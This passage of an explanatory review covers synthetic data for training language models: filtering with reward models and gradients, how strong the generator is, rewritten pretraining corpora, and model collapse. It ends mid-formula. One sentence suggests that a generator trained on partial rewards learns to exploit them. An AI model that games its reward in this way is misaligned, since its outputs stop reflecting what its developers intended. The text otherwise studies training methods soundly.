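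*FALCON* then tested the filter on 181 pairs that people had labeled. The published percentages imply that 28 pairs were mismatched and that the filter caught 20 of them while keeping 142 of the 153 good ones. The paper reports that this cut mismatched examples from 16% to 4%, but the 4% appears to be a share of the original pool. Among the pairs that passed, about 5% were mismatched. The specialized filter did much better than a 70-billion-parameter LLM judge, which caught only 8 of the 28 mismatched pairs.

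However, the main experiments don't compare students trained with and without the filter. They do show that data people rate highly can still be poor training data. Human raters gave FALCON's questions, its queries and the match between them average scores above 0.92 out of 1. Yet a student trained only on this data, which is mostly complex, reproduced the reference query exactly for 0.8% of the questions in Spider, a standard test, compared with 36% for a student trained on Spider's own examples.

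Exact matching is strict, since about a third of the errors that Lee and colleagues examined were acceptable alternatives. On a more lenient measure that compares the queries' results, the gap was much smaller, at 0.32 against 0.42. Still, when Spider examples made up 5% of the training set, exact matches rose from 0.8% to 27.1%. Scoring the quality of individual examples would not have revealed that the student mainly needed some simple queries.

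### Choosing what the student needs

A reward model gives a response the same score regardless of which student model will be trained on it. But a student learns nothing from a perfect answer that it would have given anyway. Some methods therefore measure how useful an example is to a particular student.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, tested several methods on four tasks in mathematics and logic, using a different small student model for each task. In every round, they selected 1,000 problems as seeds, and a stronger model wrote a new problem and solution from each. They then retrained the student from its original state on all the data collected so far. Each task had correct answers, and every method was allowed the same number of examples.

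One method chose the problems on which the student was most uncertain. It measured uncertainty as the student's average loss on its own answer,

−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *j* | problem, earlier tokens),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is high if the student gave a low probability to the tokens it wrote. Another method chose the problems on which a reward model gave the student's answers the lowest scores. This reverses the usual filter, because a low score here suggests that the student has something to learn.

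Selecting data by uncertainty worked best overall. Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best method on each task. Selecting by reward model score was less reliable. It did slightly better than uncertainty on a set of logic problems, but worse than random selection on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Kessler and colleagues found that the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so a low score was partly a sign of a short answer rather than a hard problem. Two methods that also aimed for variety did little better than random selection.

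Choosing seeds carefully can only help if the new problems resemble them. The resemblance was weak for individual problems because the generator often made them easier or harder when rewriting them. Over a whole dataset, though, seeds that were difficult for the student led to new problems that were also difficult.

Developers can also find useful prompts by looking at how much reward scores vary between models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model on the 1,000 prompts where the 19 models' scores differed most. It scored 5.06 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.41 when trained on a random set. For a small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, the high-variance prompts raised the score from 7.14 to 7.27, while 1,000 random examples lowered it to 6.79.

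Combining several such measures gave the best result for the instruction-tuned Llama model, a score of 7.10 compared with 6.36 for random examples. But the researchers appear to have tuned the weight of each measure on the same benchmarks they used to score the model, and with equal weights the score was 6.91.

When some human data is available, a developer can measure usefulness more directly. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, compared gradients, which describe how the student's parameters would have to change to reduce its error on an example. For a small training step of size *η*, training on a synthetic example *s* reduces the error on real data by approximately

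*η* × (**g**_real · **g**_*s*),

where **g**_real is the gradient for real examples and **g**_*s* is the gradient for the synthetic one. The product is positive if both call for a similar change. The method, called FROST, uses a running average for **g**_real and computes the product during training, so an example can be useful early on and useless later.

Wu's group tested FROST on text-to-SQL using 8,659 human examples, 34,636 synthetic examples and a student model with 0.5 billion parameters. They scored the student by running the queries it wrote.

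| Training data | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Human examples only | 57.1% |
| Human and all synthetic examples | 64.8% |
| Synthetic examples cut by 20.4% at random | 64.1% |
| Same cut, using an earlier gradient method (GREATS) | 65.3% |
| Same cut, using FROST | 65.7% |

This design meets every condition of a fair test, except that the filter isn't a reward model. Training on the selected data beat training on a random subset by 1.6 points and training on the full pool by 0.9. The test set has only about 1,000 questions, so 0.9 points is about nine questions. Adding the synthetic data had a larger effect, improving the result by 7.7 points.

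As with overoptimization of a reward score, the examples that scored highest on this measure weren't always the best to train on. In an experiment with images, batches with very high products reached a higher peak accuracy early on, but after 30 steps they were at 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches in the middle of the range. FROST therefore keeps moderate batches whole and removes individual examples only from the others, including some examples with extremely high products.

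### Do stronger generators make better students?

Fine-tuning on data from a generator much worse than the student can make the student worse. Mehri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of three synthetic datasets from 2023. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 22.9% to 10.8% with Alpaca, 13.7% with Evol-Instruct and 13.6% with UltraChat. Its average answer shrank from about 2,200 characters to between 500 and 950. The student had already been through extensive post-training, and it learned to imitate answers that were shorter and probably worse than its own. Filtering might have reduced the damage, but even the best answers in such datasets may be worse than the student's own.

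Once the generator is good enough, how a developer uses it can matter more than how strong it is. A model trained on Mehri's 10,000 examples from GPT-4o mini, which cost less than $20, scored 44.0% on AlpacaEval and 35.9% on Arena-Hard. A model trained on an earlier set of 4,000 examples, written with GPT-4 at a reported cost of $600, scored 43.3% on AlpacaEval and 25.2% on Arena-Hard.

The *OpenThoughts* experiments give a cleaner comparison because every generator answered the same questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern across 20 generators and five students in *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Reward scores alone didn't reliably predict which generator would work best. Predictions improved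 when the researchers also considered how probable the responses were under the student model, presumably because a small model learns little from text very unlike its own.

A model can surpass the one that generated its training data. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA first used data from Mixtral to train an early version of its much larger base model. The resulting assistant surpassed Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it to generate the next round of data and trained a later, stronger version of the base model on that data. NVIDIA calls this process iterative weak-to-strong alignment.

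This was possible because the larger base model had already learned more during pretraining than Mixtral had, and fine-tuning mainly trained it to use that knowledge in conversation. The reward model may also have helped by removing Mixtral's worst responses, so that the student was trained on responses better than Mixtral's average. But NVIDIA improved the base model and the data together and didn't measure how much the filter contributed.

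### Why uneven pools benefit most

A simple calculation explains why the same reward model can help a lot on one pool and hardly at all on another. Suppose that the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and that the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *τ*. Keeping the highest-scoring half then raises average quality by

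0.80 × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²).

If *σ* and *τ* are both 1, the gain is 0.56. Halving the spread of the responses, to *σ* = 0.5, reduces the gain by about two thirds, to 0.18, because the best responses are then closer to the average and harder for the reward model to identify. The developer discards half of the data in both cases.

This fits the HelpSteer2 results, where the reward model helped much more with volunteers' conversations than with synthetic ones. The *CROWDSELECT* results only partly fit this pattern. Using the highest-scoring answers instead of random ones raised MT-Bench scores by 0.27 on prompts where the models' scores differed most, and by 0.04 where they differed least. But on Arena-Hard the gains were almost the same, at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

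The calculation also treats all examples of equal quality as equally useful, which they aren't. Thresholds and top-fraction rules favor easy prompts, so they tend to remove the hard problems that a student model might learn most from.

In an extreme example, Lee and colleagues tried a filter that kept a text-to-SQL pair only if a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce the query within three attempts. It removed 26 of the 28 mismatched pairs but kept only 15 of the 153 good ones. Since 2 of the 17 pairs it kept were mismatched, the filtered data was only slightly cleaner than the original pool. Another version, which used a much smaller model fine-tuned on the unfiltered data, removed all 28 mismatched pairs but kept only 6 good ones. A query that a model can reproduce exactly is also likely to be short and conventional, so the good pairs that survive either version are probably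 ones that a capable student model could already handle.

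## Does model-written text improve pretraining?

Adding model-written text to human web text usually produces a better pretrained model than using the same amount of web text alone, especially when the generator rewrites existing documents instead of inventing new ones. Training on synthetic text alone has given mixed results. Many of the largest gains are on tests whose questions resemble the synthetic text, which makes it harder to tell how much the pretrained model has learned.

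### Writing from scratch and rephrasing

In the textbook style, which Microsoft's phi models popularized, the generator writes a lesson on a given topic using facts it learned in training. In rephrasing, the facts should come from the source document, and the output keeps the variety of the web.

Niklaus and colleagues used four forms for FinePhrase: a table followed by a question, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, and a step-by-step tutorial. One source document is about the Los Angeles architect Paul Revere Williams. The table lists his celebrity clients, and the question asks who they were. The FAQ has short entries on his early career, clients and curved staircases.

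For the word problem, the generator wrote a question about who Williams was and answered it with a paragraph about his life. It could have used the number of buildings he designed: if he designed 2,500 and 2,000 were in Los Angeles, how many were elsewhere (2,500 − 2,000 = 500)? The other outputs have mistakes too. The FAQ entries have headings but no questions, and the answer below the table names a client who isn't in the table. The generator was SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and it was the best one the group tested.

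### Faster training with a mixture

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write three kinds of text: rewrites in clear, Wikipedia-like English, rewrites as questions and answers, and textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. They compared training on each kind alone with training on unfiltered web text and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic.

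They measured each model's loss on a varied collection of English text, where a lower loss means better predictions. For each mixture, they fitted the formula

*L*(*D*) = *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *B* and *β* describe how quickly the rest disappears. They fitted it to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and its predictions for 200 billion were off by only 0.41% on average.

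With large data budgets, training on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so matching even a small improvement can take many times more tokens. The baseline was also fairly weak by current standards, because developers now filter web text heavily. Filtering alone might have produced some of the same speed-up.

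Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. A mixture that was one-third textbook text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture that was two-thirds textbook text did not.

Vocabulary seems to be part of the reason. Rephrasing slightly narrows the range of words, and a student has a high loss on words that are common in the test but rare in its training data, such as stray Danish or Turkish words. None of the training sets covered all of these words, which helps explain why mixtures did better than single sources. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the best mixtures beat web text, which had the widest range of words and the word frequencies closest to those of the test. Kang and colleagues suggest a more complex trade-off between quality and diversity.

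Synthetic text looked less useful for larger models. When the group extrapolated to such models trained on 50 billion tokens, rephrased text alone fell behind web text, and the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture shrank.

### The form of the rewrite

Niklaus and colleagues compared many more kinds of rewriting and measured the results with benchmarks instead of loss. In their standard experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on 21 billion tokens. Half of the tokens came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated highly educational. The other half were rewrites of the same kind of page by Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Some of the rewriting prompts came from three earlier rephrasing projects, Nemotron-CC, BeyondWeb and REWIRE. The table gives the student's average score on 12 benchmarks.

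| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM, a filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ | 11.82 |
| FineWeb-HQ and word problems | 15.31 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tables | 14.83 |
| FineWeb-HQ and question-answer pairs (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| FineWeb-HQ and FAQs | 14.45 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb-HQ and continuations of the document (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 |
| FineWeb-HQ and planned rewrites (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
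| FineWeb-HQ and Wikipedia-style paraphrases (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| FineWeb-HQ and summaries (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 |
| FineWeb-HQ and extracted knowledge (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |

The group used DCLM as its main baseline because it was the best existing corpus the group tested. Only five kinds of rewriting beat DCLM, and all five had a definite structure. But nearly every kind beat FineWeb-HQ alone, which is the fairer baseline for judging what rewriting adds, since both halves of the mixture came from FineWeb-HQ.

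In a smaller experiment, the group rewrote DCLM pages as tutorials. Mixing these with DCLM, however, gave a score of 13.69, no better than DCLM alone. The same tutorials mixed with FineWeb-HQ scored 14.77, so some of the advantage over DCLM may come from combining two web corpora with different strengths. Tutorials were the weakest of the four FinePhrase forms, and tables or word problems might still improve on DCLM without a second web corpus.

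The quality of both the human half of the mixture and the pages rewritten as tutorials mattered. With low-quality pages for both, the score was 9.63. Using FineWeb-HQ only for the human half raised it to 12.99, using it only as the source of the tutorials raised it to 13.61, and using it for both raised it to 14.30. Improving either half therefore gave most of the gain from improving both. The 12.99 is also higher than the 11.82 for FineWeb-HQ alone, so even low-quality pages can be rewritten into useful training text.

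The gain over FineWeb-HQ is far too large to be due to chance. The group repeated the comparison in 72 runs, using tables written by SmolLM2, four sizes of student and several random seeds. The tables raised the score by 4.7 to 5.2 points at every student size, from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points.

FinePhrase applies all four forms with SmolLM2 as the generator. Its 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 GPU hours to generate, compared with roughly 352,000 for REWIRE's 400 billion. The best version, made of tables, scored 17.18 when mixed with FineWeb-HQ.

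### Knowledge or test format?

Training on the word problems beat training on DCLM by 1.54 points, mainly because the student got better at answering questions about text. About 60% of the gain came from SQuAD v2, a set of questions about given passages, and another 30% came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the score rose only from 10.87 to 12.36.

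Niklaus and colleagues warn that good general training data differs from data that matches the format of a benchmark. Their detailed results let us roughly separate the two, because plain paraphrases contain the same information as question-answer pairs but aren't written as questions.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ | 17.31 | 34.54 |
| FineWeb-HQ and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 19.46 | 42.90 |
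| FineWeb-HQ and question-answer pairs | 21.56 | 51.65 |

On both tests, paraphrases produced about half the gain that question-answer pairs did. This gain can't come from practice with questions, so the student probably learned more from the rewritten text. The rest of the gain from question-answer pairs could come from practice with the format, although questions may also teach facts well. The paraphrases may have helped partly by matching the style of SQuAD, since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and the paraphrases imitate its style.

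Students trained on the mixtures did worse than the DCLM student on two tests of everyday common sense. HellaSwag tests the ability to predict how an ordinary scene continues, and PIQA covers practical physical tasks. The student trained on the mixture with word problems scored 7.68 on HellaSwag and 6.11 on PIQA, compared with 9.25 and 7.42 for the DCLM student. The group attributes the lower scores to the narrower language of synthetic text.

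But the student trained on FineWeb-HQ alone scored 7.51 and 5.73, so adding word problems didn't lower either score. Selecting educational pages had probably already removed much of the everyday writing that helps on these tests. When both halves of the mixture came from DCLM, the student scored 9.16 and 7.50, about the same as with DCLM alone.

The loss is clearer when the human half is missing:

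| Form of the rewrites | Average, synthetic only | Average, mixed | HellaSwag, synthetic only | HellaSwag, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 | 6.63 | 7.70 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 | 6.05 | 7.38 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 | 6.39 | 7.71 |

Mixing in human text improved the average for all four forms, though only barely for word problems. Even without it, all four beat FineWeb-HQ's average of 11.82. Kang and colleagues, however, found that rephrased text alone was no better than web text. They measured how well a student predicts ordinary writing, which a student trained only on tables and FAQs has rarely seen.

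### Tidier data, worse students

Niklaus and colleagues also compared generators from six model families, all with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. Averaged over the four forms, students trained on SmolLM2's text scored highest, at 16.55, and those trained on text from Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored lowest, at 14.49.

Yet Qwen followed the instructions much better. In a sample of 1,000 word problems from each generator, all of Qwen's had a complete solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's did. In a larger sample, 79% of Qwen's equations were correct, compared with 57% of SmolLM2's. In that sample, 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits. A developer who used a verifier or a reward model to choose between these datasets would probably have picked the one that was worse for pretraining.

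The group's explanation is template collapse, in which a generator follows one pattern so consistently that its output becomes repetitive. Of 10,000 word problems from Qwen, 7,619 began with the same ten characters. Qwen produced only 40 different openings, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897.

Repetition is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weak. Across generators and prompts, the correlation between rigid formatting and student scores was only −0.29. Falcon 3 produced the second-best data, ahead of Gemma 3, even though it had far fewer different openings (476 versus 1,857). SmolLM2 also had an unusual advantage, because its developers had fine-tuned it on rewriting tasks.

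The choice of benchmarks may also have helped SmolLM2, since more than half of its lead over Qwen came from SQuAD. A failed word problem like the one about Williams teaches no arithmetic, but it is still a question about a document, so it is good practice for SQuAD.

### How large should the generator be?

A larger generator costs more to run, so it matters whether its text is better. The table shows the standard student's scores after training on word problems generated by five sizes of Gemma 3.

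| Generator size | Average | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

The average levels off at 1 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on the prompt rather than the generator's size. Students with up to 6.2 billion parameters gave similar averages. But mathematics scores kept rising with generator size, while SQuAD scores fell sharply after 1 billion. The fall on SQuAD lowered the 27-billion generator's average by about 1 point relative to the 1-billion generator's, which is more than the total difference between the two averages. A developer who mainly wants better mathematics would have a reason to use the larger generator if the gain justified 5 to 10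 times the computing.

Other studies put the threshold higher. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistently better than text from a 3-billion one. A 70-billion model produced no further improvement, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. According to *It's All Training*, BeyondWeb found diminishing returns above about 3 billion parameters.

The three thresholds come from different generators, prompts and tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. A complicated prompt may also need a more capable generator. REWIRE's prompt has the generator analyze a document and plan improvements before rewriting it. With that prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did better than the 1-billion one (14.58 against 13.72), but larger models did no better than the 4-billion one.

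REWIRE's developers argued that rewriting poor documents requires a large model, and they used one with 70 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a 12-billion-parameter generator on low-quality pages. But they used four prompts simpler than REWIRE's, so a larger model could still help when rewriting such pages with REWIRE's prompt.

### How much of the mixture should be synthetic?

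Kang and colleagues recommend making about 30% of the pretraining data rephrased text. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, that share was best at nearly every scale they tried. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

The 30% figure is rough. The detailed search included shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between, and the main experiments add only 33%, so the best share is probably between 20% and 50%.

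Niklaus and colleagues found that a higher share of synthetic text worked best. They used SmolLM2, raised the synthetic share in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged the results over their four forms. The student scored 15.1 with 10% synthetic text, 16.4 with 50%, and between 16.7 and 16.8 with 60% to 90%. The last four scores are too close to separate, so the best share could be anywhere in that range.

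The two studies probably reached different results mostly because they measured different things. Replacing ordinary pages with FAQs gives a student model less practice at predicting ordinary text but more practice for a test made up of questions. The studies also used different prompts and generators. For a general model, a developer could reasonably start with about one-third model-written text and test higher shares on the tasks that matter most.

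### An entirely synthetic recipe

SYNTH is a pretraining corpus made entirely of model-written text. The company Pleias started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, divided them into passages, and generated about 100 questions from each. One specially trained model wrote the questions, varying their type, difficulty and style, and another wrote the reasoning and the answers. In about 20% of examples, the right response is to refuse, correct a false assumption or express doubt. The corpus has almost 80 billion tokens.

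*It's All Training* compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH with two identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The other two couldn't answer multiple-choice questions after pretraining, so Pleias fine-tuned them on about 100 million tokens of conversations and practice questions. The SYNTH model, which received no separate fine-tuning, still led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

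In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, however, the student trained on SYNTH scored 10.03, while the one trained on DCLM scored 13.77. The SYNTH student did worse on all 12 benchmarks.

One likely cause is how the models were tested. SYNTH teaches a model to answer as an assistant, usually after reasoning in a compressed notation, and Pleias tested its models as assistants. Niklaus's student saw three solved examples and had to complete the answer to a fourth question, a format that suits a model trained on ordinary documents. Pleias also trained for longer, on 158 billion tokens (about two passes through the corpus), while Niklaus's student saw only 21 billion. Finally, Pleias used two web sources as baselines, but neither was DCLM, the strongest corpus in Niklaus's study.

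A corpus built from 58,698 articles also leaves out a lot. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the SYNTH student scored 6.07 and the DCLM student scored 13.76. *It's All Training* reports the same weakness on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

SYNTH works much better on the subjects it covers. When Pleias asked its 600-million-parameter model about people and things from the source articles, 79% of the claims that could be checked against Wikipedia were correct, compared with 66% for a Qwen model of the same size. Pleias also tested a larger model trained on SYNTH on 600 articles outside the corpus. It declined to answer for 67% of them, and its accuracy on the rest fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable web-trained model declined for only 7% and was 81% accurate. SYNTH seems good for teaching a small model a chosen body of knowledge, but it doesn't yet match the web's breadth.

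### When human text runs short

Most of these experiments compared synthetic text with additional human text. A developer who has run out of new human text can only repeat text already used, which soon stops helping, so synthetic text has an easier baseline to beat.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, simulated this shortage by giving each student a tenth of the human text it would ideally have. Their method, SynPro, trains a small generator to rewrite documents and turn them into questions or other tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for quality, for staying faithful to the source, and for writing text that is useful to the student at that moment. The last reward is

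influence = *L*(text | current student) − *L*(text | student after training on reference tasks),

where *L* is the student's loss. If practice on the reference tasks makes a new text easier to predict, the text probably teaches something related to those tasks. Whenever the student stops improving, SynPro updates the generator and adds a new set of rewrites to the training data.

The table shows the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter student given 2.2 billion tokens of human text. The last row is for a student that had as much human text as it could use.

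| Training data | Average of 9 tests | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, repeated | 51.7% | 36.9% | 33.4% | 45.9% | 69.3% |
| Human text and SynPro | 55.8% | 45.9% | 41.5% | 49.2% | 69.1% |
| Unlimited human text | 55.6% | 40.6% | 38.1% | 52.6% | 71.0% |

SynPro did as well on average as unlimited human text. The researchers estimate that it was worth 3.7 times as many fresh tokens as repeating human text. It was well ahead of unlimited human text on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which are question-answering tests, but behind on HellaSwag and PIQA. The pattern was the same for a 2-billion-parameter student.

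The student was weaker on tests that require a natural continuation of a description. This wasn't a general decline in everyday reasoning, because CommonsenseQA also tests common sense. The reference tasks may have contributed to the weakness, because they came from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, and the influence reward gives higher scores to text related to them.

Both of SynPro's rewards helped. With a 400-million-parameter student, SynPro raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 50.3%, but only to 47.9% without the quality reward and 48.5% without the faithfulness reward. Training the generator raised the share of its questions and answers that were faithful from 35% to 96%.

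This is hard to reconcile with SmolLM2, which made many mistakes but still produced the best data in its comparison. One possible reason is that SynPro's student trains repeatedly on the same few documents, so it has more chances to learn an error. Another is that a generator trained with only some of the rewards learns to exploit them, which is worse than making careless mistakes.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied a more extreme shortage, with only 200 million tokens of web text. They trained a 300-million-parameter student for as long as it kept improving. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each document up to 32 times. They measured loss on new web text, so a match between the synthetic text and a question format can't explain their results.

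With careful tuning, the best student trained on human text alone reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41. A developer would need an estimated 1.48 times as much human text to reach that loss without the rewrites.

Joining related pieces of synthetic text into one very long "megadoc" got more from the same documents. Placing all 32 rewrites of a document in a row, followed by the original, raised the multiple to 1.64. Dividing the original into 33 parts and inserting model-written reasoning to connect each part to the next raised it to 1.80. Megadocs helped partly because the student could train about five times longer before it began to memorize its data. When the researchers held training length and other settings fixed, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

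The best settings drew 75% to 90% of the training data from the synthetic stream, which also contained a copy of each original text. That share is far above the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend, even though both groups measured loss. The best share evidently depends on how much unused human text is available.

These multiples count only the text the student needed. The Llama generator was trained on far more, and some of its knowledge may have reached the student through the rewrites. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the main explanation, because a student five times as large gained even more. That result makes it less likely that the rewrites help only because the student is weak, but it doesn't rule out knowledge transfer. A decisive test would use a generator trained only on the same 200 million tokens, which are too few to train a capable one.

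### A judge at pretraining scale

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) is a rare case in which developers filtered pretraining data with the kind of judge that others use for fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to train a model on instructions and answers from the start. They collected real questions from chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned them into about 18 million templates, such as "Compare and contrast" followed by two blanks. For each web document, their software found templates that the document could answer, and a 3-billion-parameter model filled in the blanks and wrote the answer.

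At least 80% of each answer had to come directly from the document. To save compute, the model wrote only the beginning and end of a quoted passage, and a program copied the rest. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters then rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those rated 4 or 5. They created more than a billion pairs.

The table compares 1.8-billion-parameter students, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. MixEval combines questions from many academic benchmarks. The last column shows how often an LLM judge preferred the FineInstructions student's answers on AlpacaEval, a set of realistic requests.

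| Training data | MixEval accuracy | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 63.6% |
| Paraphrases | 22.8% | 65.1% |
| Full Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| Nemotron-CC question-answer pairs | 27.1% | 76.1% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | – |

A single benchmark can be misleading. The student trained on Nemotron-CC question-answer pairs had the second-best result on MixEval, but it lost to the FineInstructions student more often than any other student did, including the one trained on the original documents. Short factual questions seem to have prepared it for academic tests at the expense of longer, more useful answers.

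FineInstructions did best on both measures, but the comparison favors it. Patel and colleagues tested every student directly after pretraining, when only the FineInstructions student had been trained to answer the kinds of requests people make. Developers would normally fine-tune the others before release, which could close some of the gap. The researchers also accept that their student would probably be worse at predicting ordinary text, but they don't regard that as the goal.

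Students trained with the judging step to filter their data did better overall than students trained without it. The benefit was largest on AlpacaEval, where another LLM judge did the grading.

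## Does repeated training on model output degrade models?

Repeated training on model output degrades a model if each generation trains only on text generated by the previous one. If developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it, average error stays bounded in simple mathematical models and small experiments, though rare kinds of text may still disappear. Selecting the best responses in every round raises their scores but speeds up the loss of variety.

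### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example of model collapse uses bell curves instead of language models. Take a curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new curve to those numbers. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another, and so on. The original curve represents human text, and each later curve represents a model trained only on its predecessor's output.

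The fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow, because the center of a sample is always at least as close to the sampled numbers as the true center is. With *n* samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*. At *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original value.

Most runs lose more than that, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Correcting the fit keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median run still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance eventually reaches zero with probability 1. The distribution's center also moves, typically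 by about one original standard deviation over 100 rounds.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens in a single run, partly because the average can differ from the typical run. A developer trains one line of models, and a good average over many hypothetical lines doesn't ensure that this one will avoid collapse.

Larger samples make the process much slower. With a million samples per round, the expected variance would take almost 700,000 rounds to fall by half. But rare items can disappear in the first round. If a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample does miss it, the next model can't learn the phrase, and in this simple picture no later model can recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) tracks this loss in n-gram models, which predict each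 word from the few words before it, by measuring how much of the vocabulary remains after each generation.

Shumailov and colleagues identify two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best available model. These errors can also build up over generations, and a larger sample doesn't remove them.

### The language model experiment

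For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

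The researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again, though the later models could still do part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance got only slightly worse. They also trained that version for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for all of the difference.

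A growing share of the generated text was highly probable under the original model, which fits the loss of rare material. But later models also produced some text that the original would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

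Small models often repeat themselves in this way, so the group also ran the experiment with a penalty for repeating phrases. Perplexity was twice as high as in the original runs.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, so it leaves out unusual wording even before the next model trains on the text. The experiment is good evidence that a closed loop can damage a small model, but it is little help in estimating how fast a large one would decline under ordinary sampling.

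### Keeping the human data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that old data stays on the internet after a model finishes training. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

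When new synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, the error on the original kind of story rose in every configuration the researchers tried. By the eighth round, a 125-million-parameter model was producing nonexistent words such as "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. Because this also gives later models more data, the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra data alone can't explain the benefit.

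They found the same contrast mathematically in linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that contains random noise. Let *T* be the number of examples added per round, *d* the number of input variables and *σ*² the variance of the noise. With replacement, the expected error after *n* rounds is

*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*.

With accumulation, it is

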